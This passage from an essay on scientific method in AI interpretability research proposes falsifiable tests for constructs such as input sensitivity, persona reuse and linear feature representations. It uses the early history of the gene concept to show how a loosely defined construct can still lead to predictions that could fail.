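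A possible measure is *sensitivity*, the average number of symbols in an input that would each change the answer if altered alone. If the task is to report whether a string of ten *a*s and *b*s has an odd number of *b*s, changing any letter changes the answer, so the sensitivity is 10. If the task is to report the first letter, the sensitivity is 1. Researchers could calculate the sensitivities of two rules, then train transformers on examples that fit both and predict that most runs will follow the less sensitive rule. If most runs followed the other rule, the prediction would be wrong, and the researchers could not relabel that rule as the less sensitive one because they had calculated both sensitivities before training.

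Marks and colleagues use simplicity in a looser sense when they argue that reusing existing personas is a simple way for a model to fit its post-training data. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. The analogy makes the idea plausible but doesn't measure whether reuse is simpler than the alternative. One test would be to train some copies of a model to behave like an assistant by reusing personas, and to penalise other copies for doing so. If the penalised copies learned just as quickly, with no larger changes to their weights, reuse would not be simpler in either of those respects. This test would require a reliable way to tell whether a copy was reusing personas.

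### Genes before DNA

Many productive sciences began with loosely defined constructs. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, more than 40 years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and avoided saying what genes were made of. If geneticists had waited for a precise definition, they might never have found one. Cronbach and Meehl also accepted that a new construct may have only a few connections to observations, and that its meaning becomes clearer as research adds more.

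Early geneticists could make predictions that might fail. Crossing two hybrid pea plants should produce about three plants with the dominant trait for every one without it. Crossing a hybrid with a plant that lacks the trait should produce equal numbers of each. Geneticists had to explain both ratios with the same construct, the gene, and could not choose a new kind of gene for each cross.

Geneticists also had to explain results that contradicted their theory. Gregor Mendel had proposed that plants inherit different traits independently, but later experiments found that some traits tended to be inherited together. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group proposed that the genes for those traits lie on the same chromosome and become separated more often when they are further apart. This explanation led to new predictions. For example, if genes A and B become separated in 5 per cent of offspring, and B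 and C in 10 per cent, then A and C should become separated in about 15 per cent or 5 per cent, depending on the order of the genes. A figure far from both would have counted against the explanation. By contrast, no experiment could have counted against the dormitive virtue, because it had no consequences apart from sleep.

Defenders of a loose construct can also reply that scientists rarely test a central assumption by itself. If linear representation is part of the hard core of a research programme, in Lakatos's sense, researchers have good reason to keep it after one failed autoencoder. They still need to test the specific claims they make with it and try alternatives. Lee, Canby and colleagues point out that researchers who never try non-linear methods can't rule out that those methods would have worked better.

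Researchers could compare a method that looks only for single directions with one that also allows circles and spirals, with limits on how complicated the shapes can be. They could apply both methods to the same activations and use each to predict the effects of new interventions on many features. If the second method kept making better predictions, researchers would have good reason to give up the assumption that every feature is a single direction, even if no single experiment had refuted it.
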